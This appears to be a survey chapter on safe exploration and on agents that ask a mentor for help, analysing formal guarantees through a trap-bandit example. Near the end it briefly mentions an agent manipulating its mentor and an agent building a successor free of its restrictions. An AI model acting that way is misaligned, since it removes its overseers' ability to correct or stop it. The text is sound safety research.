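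Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. Their algorithm uses the averaged world but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain transition. This gives a lower bound on the chance of return, so the agent never accepts a policy that is too risky under its own beliefs, although it may reject some safe ones.

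The test used a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars, with real terrain data. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of up to only 5 degrees, so it could enter places it couldn't leave. The table shows how much each version of the method reduced uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
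|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover required to keep a 98% chance of return did just as badly when that chance was calculated from the averaged world without the penalty. Safety and exploration therefore don't always conflict, although the rover learned more as the required chance of return fell from 98% to 70%.

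However, the chance of return is calculated from the agent's beliefs. In the absorbing trap bandit, an agent with a risk belief of 0.01 thinks it has a 99.4% chance of getting through 100 pulls of the trap arm, so 100 pulls meet the 98% requirement. With a risk belief of 0.99, the same requirement would allow only two pulls. Restricting the agent to policies with a way back protects it only from dangers it believes in, so it doesn't protect the misled agent, which doesn't believe the trap arm is dangerous.

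A system can also learn from records which actions are reversible. If vases in the records often break and never become whole again, breaking one is probably irreversible. A learner can also mark dead ends. Once it has seen somebody enter the chain of states described earlier, where every action leads closer to disaster, it can forbid the entrance. Both methods need records that contain the irreversible event. In a log of 100 quiet pulls, the trap arm always returns the agent to the same choice, so it looks reversible.

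Labels of this kind can also be too coarse. In an example from Moldovan and Abbeel, a safe policy and an unsafe one use the same action, and safety depends on how often the agent takes the risk. The trap arm is similar, since one pull is usually harmless but 100 pulls usually cause harm.

### Staying close to a known baseline

A business testing new website designs may not need every experiment to be safe, as long as it never falls far behind what the old design would have earned. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this by making one arm the default and requiring that, after every round, the agent's total expected reward is above a fixed share, such as 90%, of what the default would have earned.

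Conservative UCB, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, builds up a budget of reward that it can risk on exploration. Under a rule that the agent must earn at least 90% of what the default arm would have earned, each pull of the default arm adds 10% of its reward to the budget. The agent tries another arm only if the budget would stay at or above zero even if that arm's mean were at the bottom of its plausible range. Wu and colleagues prove that the rule holds in every round with high probability, and that following it adds a separate term to the usual regret. A simpler algorithm that builds up the whole budget before exploring multiplies the regret instead.

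The proof assumes that every arm has a mean between 0 and 1 and that extreme rewards are very unlikely. The trap arm breaks both assumptions. Suppose the default is the arm with a mean reward of 0.3, and the agent knows this mean. Each default pull adds 0.03 to the budget. The agent assumes that the other arm's mean can't be below 0, so it expects one pull to use at most 0.27 of the budget. It therefore tries the arm after nine default pulls. It keeps trying the arm every tenth round because the first few results don't narrow its estimate enough to change how often it does so.

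Over 100 rounds, the agent pulls the trap arm ten times unless a catastrophe stops it. Those ten pulls carry a 9.6% chance of catastrophe, compared with 63% for the misled greedy agent, so the rationing helps. But the rule falls far short of its guarantee of at least 27 in total expected reward, since 90 default pulls and ten trap pulls come to 27 − 93 = −66. An agent that knew the trap arm's mean could be as low as −9.3 would pull the default arm for 319 rounds before first trying the trap arm. Recovering from one actual loss of 1,000 would take more than 33,000 default pulls.

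### Capping the expected cost

A designer can cap the expected number of catastrophes instead of assigning a penalty to each one, as in the constrained problems described earlier. The standard form is the constrained Markov decision process, which gives each action a cost as well as a reward and limits the expected total cost.

But a limit on expected cost still permits some harm. Suppose the cost is the number of catastrophes, the limit is 0.1 per game, and the −1000 is left out of the reward. An agent that knows the trap arm's risk earns 0.4 more from each pull of it, so it pulls that arm ten times and reaches the limit. A thousand such games would produce about 100 catastrophes, even though the agent kept to its limit. The misled agent expects only about 0.01 catastrophes from 100 pulls, so the limit doesn't make it stop at ten. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a survey, lists constrained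 processes among the methods that encourage safety without strictly guaranteeing it.

Newer work tries to keep to the limit while the agent is still learning. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a fallback policy that is safe but not very good, for example one trained in a simulator. Their algorithm, SOOPER, works as follows:

1. Add up the cost so far in the current episode.
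2. Estimate the further cost of taking the proposed action and then following the fallback policy, with an extra penalty wherever the model of the world is uncertain.
3. If the sum is below the limit, take the action. Otherwise, switch to the fallback.

Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has used up 6. It can take an action with a pessimistic estimate of 3.5, but it switches to the fallback if the estimate is 4.5.

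The agent trains in its learned model of the world, where an episode ends whenever the fallback would take over. It then receives a cautious estimate of what the fallback would have earned, so it learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can safely do better. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the limit on expected cost and the agent approaches the best policy. They also report better safety and performance than competing methods on two sets of simulated tasks and on physical hardware. The proof assumes a safe fallback and known limits on how fast the world's dynamics, rewards and costs can change.

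Tracking the total harm so far is useful when harm builds up in small, visible amounts, but on the trap arm that total would stay at zero until the catastrophe.

### Safe while learning, or only afterwards

An algorithm that provably ends up with a safe policy may still act unsafely while learning it. Two results from late 2026 differ on this point.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a safety guarantee that covers every policy the agent tries, including the small variations it uses to find out which direction is better. The agent limits its steps so that no single update uses more than half of the safety margin it is confident of having. Each update adds at most δ to the chance that the guarantee fails, so keeping the total to 1% over 1,000 updates requires a δ of 0.00001.

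*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows violations during an initial estimation phase, but each policy used then can exceed the limit by no more than a fixed amount. With high probability, there are no violations after that phase, and the final policy has none either. The phase can be long, because the bound on its length grows with the fourth power of the number of steps in an episode and the square of the number of states. For a tiny problem with ten steps, ten states and two actions, the leading term is 2 million episodes before constants and other factors. Violations during this phase may be acceptable for a limit on energy use, but not for a limit meant to prevent an irreversible catastrophe.

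In Liaw and Plaut's intermediate approach, the agent abstains on inputs too far from familiar ones, and the distance it allows grows with the natural logarithm of the number of rounds. It divides the region within that distance into small cells and stops committing in a cell once even an optimistic estimate of the reward there is negative. With 10,000 rounds and a single input variable, the region extends 9.2 units from the familiar point, and each cell is about 0.05 wide. If rewards change by at most 1 per unit, a mistake inside the region loses at most about 9 in reward, which is small over 10,000 rounds. If rewards can in fact change by 100 per unit, the loss could be about 920.

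As long as very unfamiliar inputs are rare, the agent's regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3) with one input variable and T^(11/12) with ten. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a regret of about 460 and 4,600 over 10,000 rounds, so the guarantee is weak when there are many variables.

| Method | While the agent learns | Once it has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team testing | Catastrophes happen, but only in simulation or review | Close to the best arm, with high probability |
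| Simpler SafeOpt rule | Every setting it tries is safe | No proof that it finds the best reachable setting |
| Conservative UCB | Expected total stays near the baseline in every round | Low regret |
| SOOPER | Expected cost within the limit in every episode | Approaches the best policy |
| *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Every policy tried is within the limits | The same safety margin still applies |
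| *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* | Limited violations at first, then none | Final policy within the limit |
| Liaw and Plaut's agent | Mistakes happen, but their size is limited | Average regret approaches zero |

Each entry holds only if the method's assumptions do, and the stated failure probability doesn't include the chance that they are false. If a designer sets δ to 0.1% but is only 95% sure of the slope limit, there is a 5% chance that the guarantee doesn't apply, and lowering δ further doesn't reduce that chance. It would help more to check the slope limit, the fallback policy or the red team's list of failures, or to find a mentor who already knows which actions are safe.

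## Letting the agent ask for help

A mentor is a person or trusted policy that the agent can ask what to do. On its own, the agent gets strong evidence about the trap arm only from a catastrophe. With a mentor, it can learn about the arm without anyone pulling it. If the mentor chooses the arm with the lower reward, that choice is evidence that the other arm is dangerous.

The mentor needn't be very reliable. If the mentor takes the right arm for the actual world with probability x, seeing the mentor take the lower-paying arm multiplies the agent's odds that the world is risky by x / (1 − x). A greedy agent with a risk belief of 1% leaves the better-paying arm if this factor is above about 4.1, so a mentor who is right 81% of the time is enough. A mentor who is right 90% of the time raises the agent's risk belief to 8.3%.

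But the mentor has to know something the agent doesn't. A person who has only seen the arm pay out without a catastrophe knows no more than the agent. Someone who built the machine, or has records of what happened to other agents that used a similar one, could know that the better-paying arm is the trap. Kosoy argues that people already have the knowledge needed for any task a person can do. Much of it is intuitive and hard to write down as a formal prior, so it may be easier to let the agent ask.

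### What an answer is worth to the agent

If asking for help reduces an agent's reward, the agent will ask only if it expects the answer to gain it more than asking loses. One example is the planning agent that survives a catastrophe, plays 100 rounds and already knows which arm gives the higher reward. If it was going to pull that arm, a correct answer saves it about 609 in a risky world. If it was going to avoid the arm, a correct answer gains it 40 in a safe world. An agent that believes the world is risky with probability α therefore values the answer at the smaller of 609α and 40(1 − α).

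| Risk belief | Value the agent puts on a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 6.1 |
| 0.06 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 |

The misled agent would give up at most 6.1 units of reward for an answer. If 99% of worlds are risky, the answer is worth about 600 on average, yet the agent won't ask if it has to give up 10. After 50 quiet pulls, it values the answer at only 2.3. A greedy agent would never give up any reward to ask, because it ignores the value of information.

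An agent that is too pessimistic also won't ask for help. The infra-Bayesian agent of Aryal and colleagues wouldn't give up any reward for an answer if it used its worst-case rule to decide whether to ask. Its worst case is the risky world, where it already pulls the right arm, so an answer can't improve its worst-case outcome.

An agent that asks for help only when it expects the benefit of an answer to outweigh the downside of asking is therefore least likely to ask when it is confidently wrong. The designs below use other rules for when to ask, but in two of them a wrong prior can still stop the agent from asking.

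### Asking when a remaining hypothesis rules out the action

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any single decision to the mentor, then see what the mentor did and what happened. The agent considers a finite number N of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the mentor behaves in it, and one of them is true. The mentor must be "sane", meaning it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and takes a long-term optimal action with at least some small probability ε.

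The algorithm works as follows:

1. At the start of each block of rounds, draw one hypothesis at random from the current beliefs and plan to follow the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, check whether the mentor would never take that action under any of the remaining hypotheses. If so, let the mentor act instead.
3. Update the beliefs on the result, including the mentor's choice.
4. Discard every hypothesis whose probability has dropped below a threshold η.

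Questions become rare because the agent asks only when its remaining hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do. Each answer therefore removes some minimum amount of uncertainty on average. The uncertainty starts at only ln N, so the expected number of questions is on the order of ln N / (ηε).

Kosoy proves that, with suitable settings, the agent's regret grows no faster than the 3/4 power of its planning horizon, and the number of questions it asks no faster than the 1/4 power. For a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the bounds are 1,000 for regret and 10 for questions, before constants. The constants grow at least as fast as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so a hundred times as many hypotheses makes both bounds about a thousand times larger or more. Handing every decision to the mentor wouldn't achieve low regret, because a sane mentor may take the best action only occasionally.

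In the absorbing trap bandit, a sane mentor never pulls the trap arm in a risky world. In a safe world, both arms are harmless, so suppose the mentor pulls each half the time. The misled agent usually draws the safe world and plans to pull the trap arm, which has the higher reward there. But the risky world is still among the agent's hypotheses, and the mentor would never pull the trap arm in that world, so the agent asks the mentor for help.

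If the world is risky, the mentor takes the lower-paying arm, and each such answer doubles the agent's odds that the world is risky. After at most 15 of these answers, the probability of the safe world is below 0.5%, and an agent with η = 0.005 permanently discards it and never pulls the trap arm. If the world is safe, the mentor takes the better-paying arm after two questions on average, which proves to the agent that the arm is safe.

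This works only if the agent hasn't already discarded the risky world. Suppose η is 0.02. The agent asks once and sees the mentor take the lower-paying arm, which raises its risk belief from 1% to 1.98%. That is still below the threshold, so it discards the risky world and pulls the trap arm from then on without asking again. Kosoy's theorem avoids this case by starting with all N hypotheses equally likely, but a designer who uses an unequal prior has to set η well below the probability of the least likely serious danger.

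The threshold must be above zero. Otherwise, the agent would keep asking for help as long as any hypothesis ruled out the action, however unlikely that hypothesis had become. Kosoy describes the threshold as a way to let the agent take calculated risks.

### Treating every new event as a possible disaster

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can avoid a disaster its designers never thought of. The agent ranks the worlds it considers by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those worlds.

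To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, then calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts whenever every option has a worst case of zero, the lowest possible reward.

If the only possible worlds are the safe and risky ones, this agent can be as badly misled as an ordinary Bayesian. With a risk belief of 0.01 and β = 0.95, the safe world alone holds 0.99 of the agent's belief, which is more than β requires. The agent expects 0.7 per round from the better-paying arm, and no mentor in either world could earn more, so the probability of asking is zero and the agent pulls the trap arm.

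With β = 0.995 the agent keeps the risky world and takes the lower-paying arm, but it still rarely asks for help. The theory requires rewards between 0 and 1, so a designer would have to rescale rewards that run from −1000 to 1. The difference of 0.4 between the arms then becomes 0.0004. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, as in one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the agent asks about once in 5,000 rounds. In a safe world, the mentor would have to make about 70 quiet pulls of the better-paying arm before the agent dropped the risky world, which would take about 350,000 rounds. A designer could speed this up by making very small random amounts more likely.

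The agent's main protection comes from a much larger set of worlds. For each world and each event simple enough to check for, the set includes a copy of that world that is identical until the event happens, after which the reward is zero forever. Until then, the copy and the original make the same predictions, so no evidence can distinguish them. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps the copy among its top worlds and won't cause the event. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior uses the same device, but here the agent can let the mentor act first.

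Let w be the prior probability of the true world and c the weight of its copy relative to the original. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w).

The designer doesn't have to know what the event is. If the mentor never causes the event, it probably never happens. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help goes to zero. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

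In the running example, the event is the first pull of the better-paying arm. If each copy has a thousandth of the weight of its original and the risky world has a prior of 0.01, limiting the chance of failure to 5% requires β = 0.9999995. A lower β is enough for this bandit because the safe world also has a copy, in which the first pull of the better-paying arm leads to zero reward forever. The safe world has a prior of 0.99, so its copy is 99 times as probable as the risky world's, and β = 0.9995 is enough to keep it. The agent then avoids the trap arm because nobody has pulled it before, even though the agent gives the actual danger almost no weight.

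At the start, neither arm has been pulled, so each has a worst case of zero and the mentor has to act. If the mentor pulls the lower-paying arm, the agent can then pull it too.

Letting the mentor act for a while at the beginning, which Cohen and Hutter suggest could raise the weight of the true world, wouldn't do so in the trap bandit. Their agent keeps separate beliefs about the world and about the mentor, so it learns about the world only from what happens after the mentor acts. The lower-paying arm gives the same rewards in both worlds, so the agent could watch the mentor choose it a thousand times without changing its risk belief. In Kosoy's design, the mentor's choice is itself evidence, because each hypothesis covers both the world and the mentor.

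### A simpler version of the pessimistic agent

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar effect by telling the agent that a reward of −L is possible, although actual rewards are always between 0 and 1. Once the agent has been getting rewards near the top of that range, it can gain little and lose a lot by trying something new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value drops to −1 or below. With L = 1,000 and ordinary rewards averaging 0.7, a 0.17% chance of permanent disaster is enough for the mentor to take over.

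Mentors also take over at random, even when the agent is confident. These handovers become less frequent over time, but each lasts longer. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the schedule used in the proof, mentors would still be choosing about 70% of the actions after a million rounds. Their share eventually goes to zero, and the agent matches its best mentor in all but roughly T^(2/3) of T rounds.

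The safety result also limits how quickly the agent follows a precedent. The agent can cause an event for the nth time only if n log²(n + 1) exceeds an amount proportional to L. If L is large enough, one mistaken pull of the trap arm by the mentor doesn't make the arm acceptable to the agent, but many such pulls eventually do.

Neither Ebtekar and Cohen's agent nor Cohen and Hutter's earlier one is practical as it stands. The first can't be computed at all, and the second can be computed only with a great deal of computing power. Both also avoid harmless new actions along with dangerous ones. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent may never be able to attempt something that is simple to describe but that no mentor can do.

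### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues do not use Bayesian beliefs, partly because computing them is often impractical. In each round, their agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor for help. The objective is the product of survival chances described earlier, but the agent never sees these payoffs. Regret is the mentor's probability of surviving minus the agent's.

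The approach replaces the prior with an assumption called "local generalization". If the mentor takes an action in one situation, taking the same action in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do there. The extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent's rate of asking goes to zero, then in some problems it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a long enough game, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. To construct such a problem, they divide the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and asking about one section gives no information about the rest.

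Suppose there are a million rounds with inputs spread evenly over 10,000 sections, the agent asks 1,000 questions, and L is 1. At least 9,000 sections remain in which it can only guess, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. A wrong action there has an average risk of only one in 40,000. But the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of surviving is

e^(−450,000 / 40,000) ≈ 0.00001.

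The mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, so the positive result requires it to belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Either the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or it must have a finite VC dimension and the inputs must not be too concentrated in a few places. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of choices the class can produce.

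Under either condition, the algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, lowers the weights of policies that don't match the mentor's answers, and draws a policy at random according to the weights. If the mentor hasn't chosen the proposed action in a similar enough situation, the algorithm asks the mentor what to do. It also asks some questions at random. The weights keep the number of mistakes down, while the familiarity check limits the harm from each one. As the game gets longer, both the total extra risk and the rate of questions go to zero.

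The original trap bandit presents the same situation in every round. The agent starts with no answers from the mentor, so it asks for help, and a mentor who knows about the danger takes the lower-paying arm. If the algorithm later proposes the better-paying arm, the agent asks again because the mentor has never chosen that arm. The misled agent's error can't occur because the algorithm doesn't use a belief about the risk. But if an overcautious mentor never takes the better-paying arm in a safe world, the agent will never take it either.

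### Earning reward as well as surviving

Most systems have purposes besides avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to an agent that should also earn reward in a world where some actions have permanent effects and nobody resets it. Regret is the difference between the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point and the agent's total reward, so an agent that goes to Hell when the mentor would have gone to Heaven has very large regret.

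The proof uses the safety result to bound the agent's regret. An agent that never sees payoffs behaves the same way whatever they are, so the safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that meets the assumptions. One such function measures how far the agent's actions take it from where the mentor's actions would have taken it. If the total extra risk by this measure is R over T rounds, and each round's reward is at most 1, the agent's regret is at most (T + 1)R.

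Both regret and the number of questions then grow more slowly than T, but only slightly so if the situation has many variables. The table gives the growth rates at a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| | One variable | Ten variables |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Plaut and colleagues | 100,000 | 720,000 |
| Extra risk of catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Questions, extended version | 32,000 | 530,000 |
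| Extra risk of irreparable harm, extended version | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Lost reward, extended version | 32,000 | 530,000 |

With ten variables, the agent would ask for help in more than half of all rounds and still have little protection. According to the paper, the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Starting with a set of recorded decisions could reduce the number of questions considerably, because the agent would no longer have to ask about every kind of situation.

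Kosoy's result also covers reward in worlds with traps, but only if the number of states is finite. It measures regret against the best possible policy, so the agent can eventually outperform a mediocre mentor. The extended result allows infinitely many states but guarantees only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor.

### Mentors who make mistakes

Asking for help doesn't protect the agent if the mentor shares its wrong belief, because the mentor will pull the trap arm when asked. Kosoy's agent takes this as proof that the arm is safe, Cohen and Hutter's agent treats it as a precedent, and the agent of Plaut and colleagues now counts the action as familiar. In each case, the agent then keeps pulling the arm by itself.

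In Kosoy's design, one mistake by the mentor can permanently mislead the agent. Suppose the mentor knows about the trap but pulls the trap arm by mistake 1% of the time. If the agent asks for help 15 times, the chance of at least one mistake is 14%. The agent believes that a mentor in a risky world would never pull that arm, so a single mistake reduces its belief that the world is risky to zero, and it pulls the trap arm in every later round.

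Telling the agent that the mentor sometimes slips doesn't fix this. The agent asks only if, under some hypothesis, the mentor would *never* take the action. If every hypothesis allows for slips, even at a rate of one in a billion, the agent never asks about the trap arm. A designer could have the agent ask whenever the mentor's probability of taking the action is below some small threshold, but Kosoy's proof doesn't cover that rule.

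But the mentor doesn't have to understand the danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even though they would never carry it out themselves. Someone who has always used the lower-paying arm out of habit protects their agent just as well as an expert would. An overseer who approves or blocks the agent's actions, as in *Trial without Error*, has a harder job because they must recognise each dangerous action when the agent proposes it.

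Kosoy's agent would infer too much from that habit. In a safe world, a mentor who never takes the better-paying arm isn't sane in Kosoy's sense, so the agent would treat the avoidance as evidence of danger. It would lose 0.4 per round but survive.

Earlier versions of Kosoy's approach show how much one has to assume about the mentor. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents asking for help as a way to avoid both traps and "Bayesian paranoia", in which an agent is too cautious to try anything. It requires the best action to be the mentor's most likely choice, though it also allows for "corrupt states", in which the mentor's choices are no longer informative, for example because the agent has manipulated the mentor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* relaxes the requirement on the mentor's choices: the mentor must avoid catastrophic actions and have some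 chance of choosing a nearly optimal one.

A mentor can also take over too late. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor inherits the situation other policies have created, so a mentor who would never have got into a dangerous situation may not know how to get out of it. The agent might also build a successor that lacks its restrictions, and the mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

A guarantee that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor means little if the mentor isn't safe. A mentor with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, and an agent with no regret would have the same chance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

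### Failing to notice that a situation is new

Plaut and colleagues' agent can also be overconfident if it wrongly treats a new situation as familiar. Suppose the mentor has shown it the better-paying arm on a safe machine, and it then meets a risky machine whose readings look the same. The distance between the two is zero, so the agent pulls that arm without asking for help. Local generalization doesn't hold here because the readings don't show which machine is risky.

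*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a 3.1 mm spot shouldn't count as similar to a 3 mm one, even though their sizes are close. The agent doesn't need a full description of every situation, but it must be able to measure how different each one is from earlier ones. The proof assumes that this measurement is perfect, but reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem.

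A designer can test for this before deployment by giving the agent situations in which the mentor would act differently and counting how often the agent fails to ask for help. Some of these situations should look ordinary, because an agent that asks only about strange-looking inputs would pass a test that contained nothing else.

### The cost of questions

These theorems limit the number or rate of questions separately from regret, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* remarks that it is unclear how to choose the tradeoff between the two. If each answer takes a person one minute, 32,000 questions take about 530 hours. That may be acceptable for a surgical robot with a doctor already in the room, but it would be too much for a cheap service with millions of users.

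If the designer does penalize the agent for asking questions, the penalty should reflect the designer's own estimate of the danger. Letting the agent ask a fixed number of questions without penalty would keep the penalty from deterring a misled agent, as long as the agent has to ask at least one of them before it first pulls an arm the mentor hasn't pulled.

### Testing whether an agent asks in time

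The results in this section are theorems. Ebtekar and Cohen write that experiments are needed to find out whether their agent can be both safe and useful enough for real tasks. The trap bandit would be a simple first test if the experimenter added a third option that lets a mentor choose the arm for that round.

The most important measurement would be how many times the agent pulls the trap arm before its first question. The total number of questions could be misleading, because an agent might ask 20 times but only after a catastrophe. The experimenter should vary the agent's starting risk belief, the penalty for asking and the mentor's error rate separately. With a reliable mentor and no penalty for asking, Kosoy's agent with a starting risk belief of 0.01 should never pull the trap arm if its threshold η is 0.005, but should pull it from the second round onwards if η is 0.02. If the mentor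 is wrong 1% of the time, the agent with the lower threshold should also end up pulling the trap arm in some runs.
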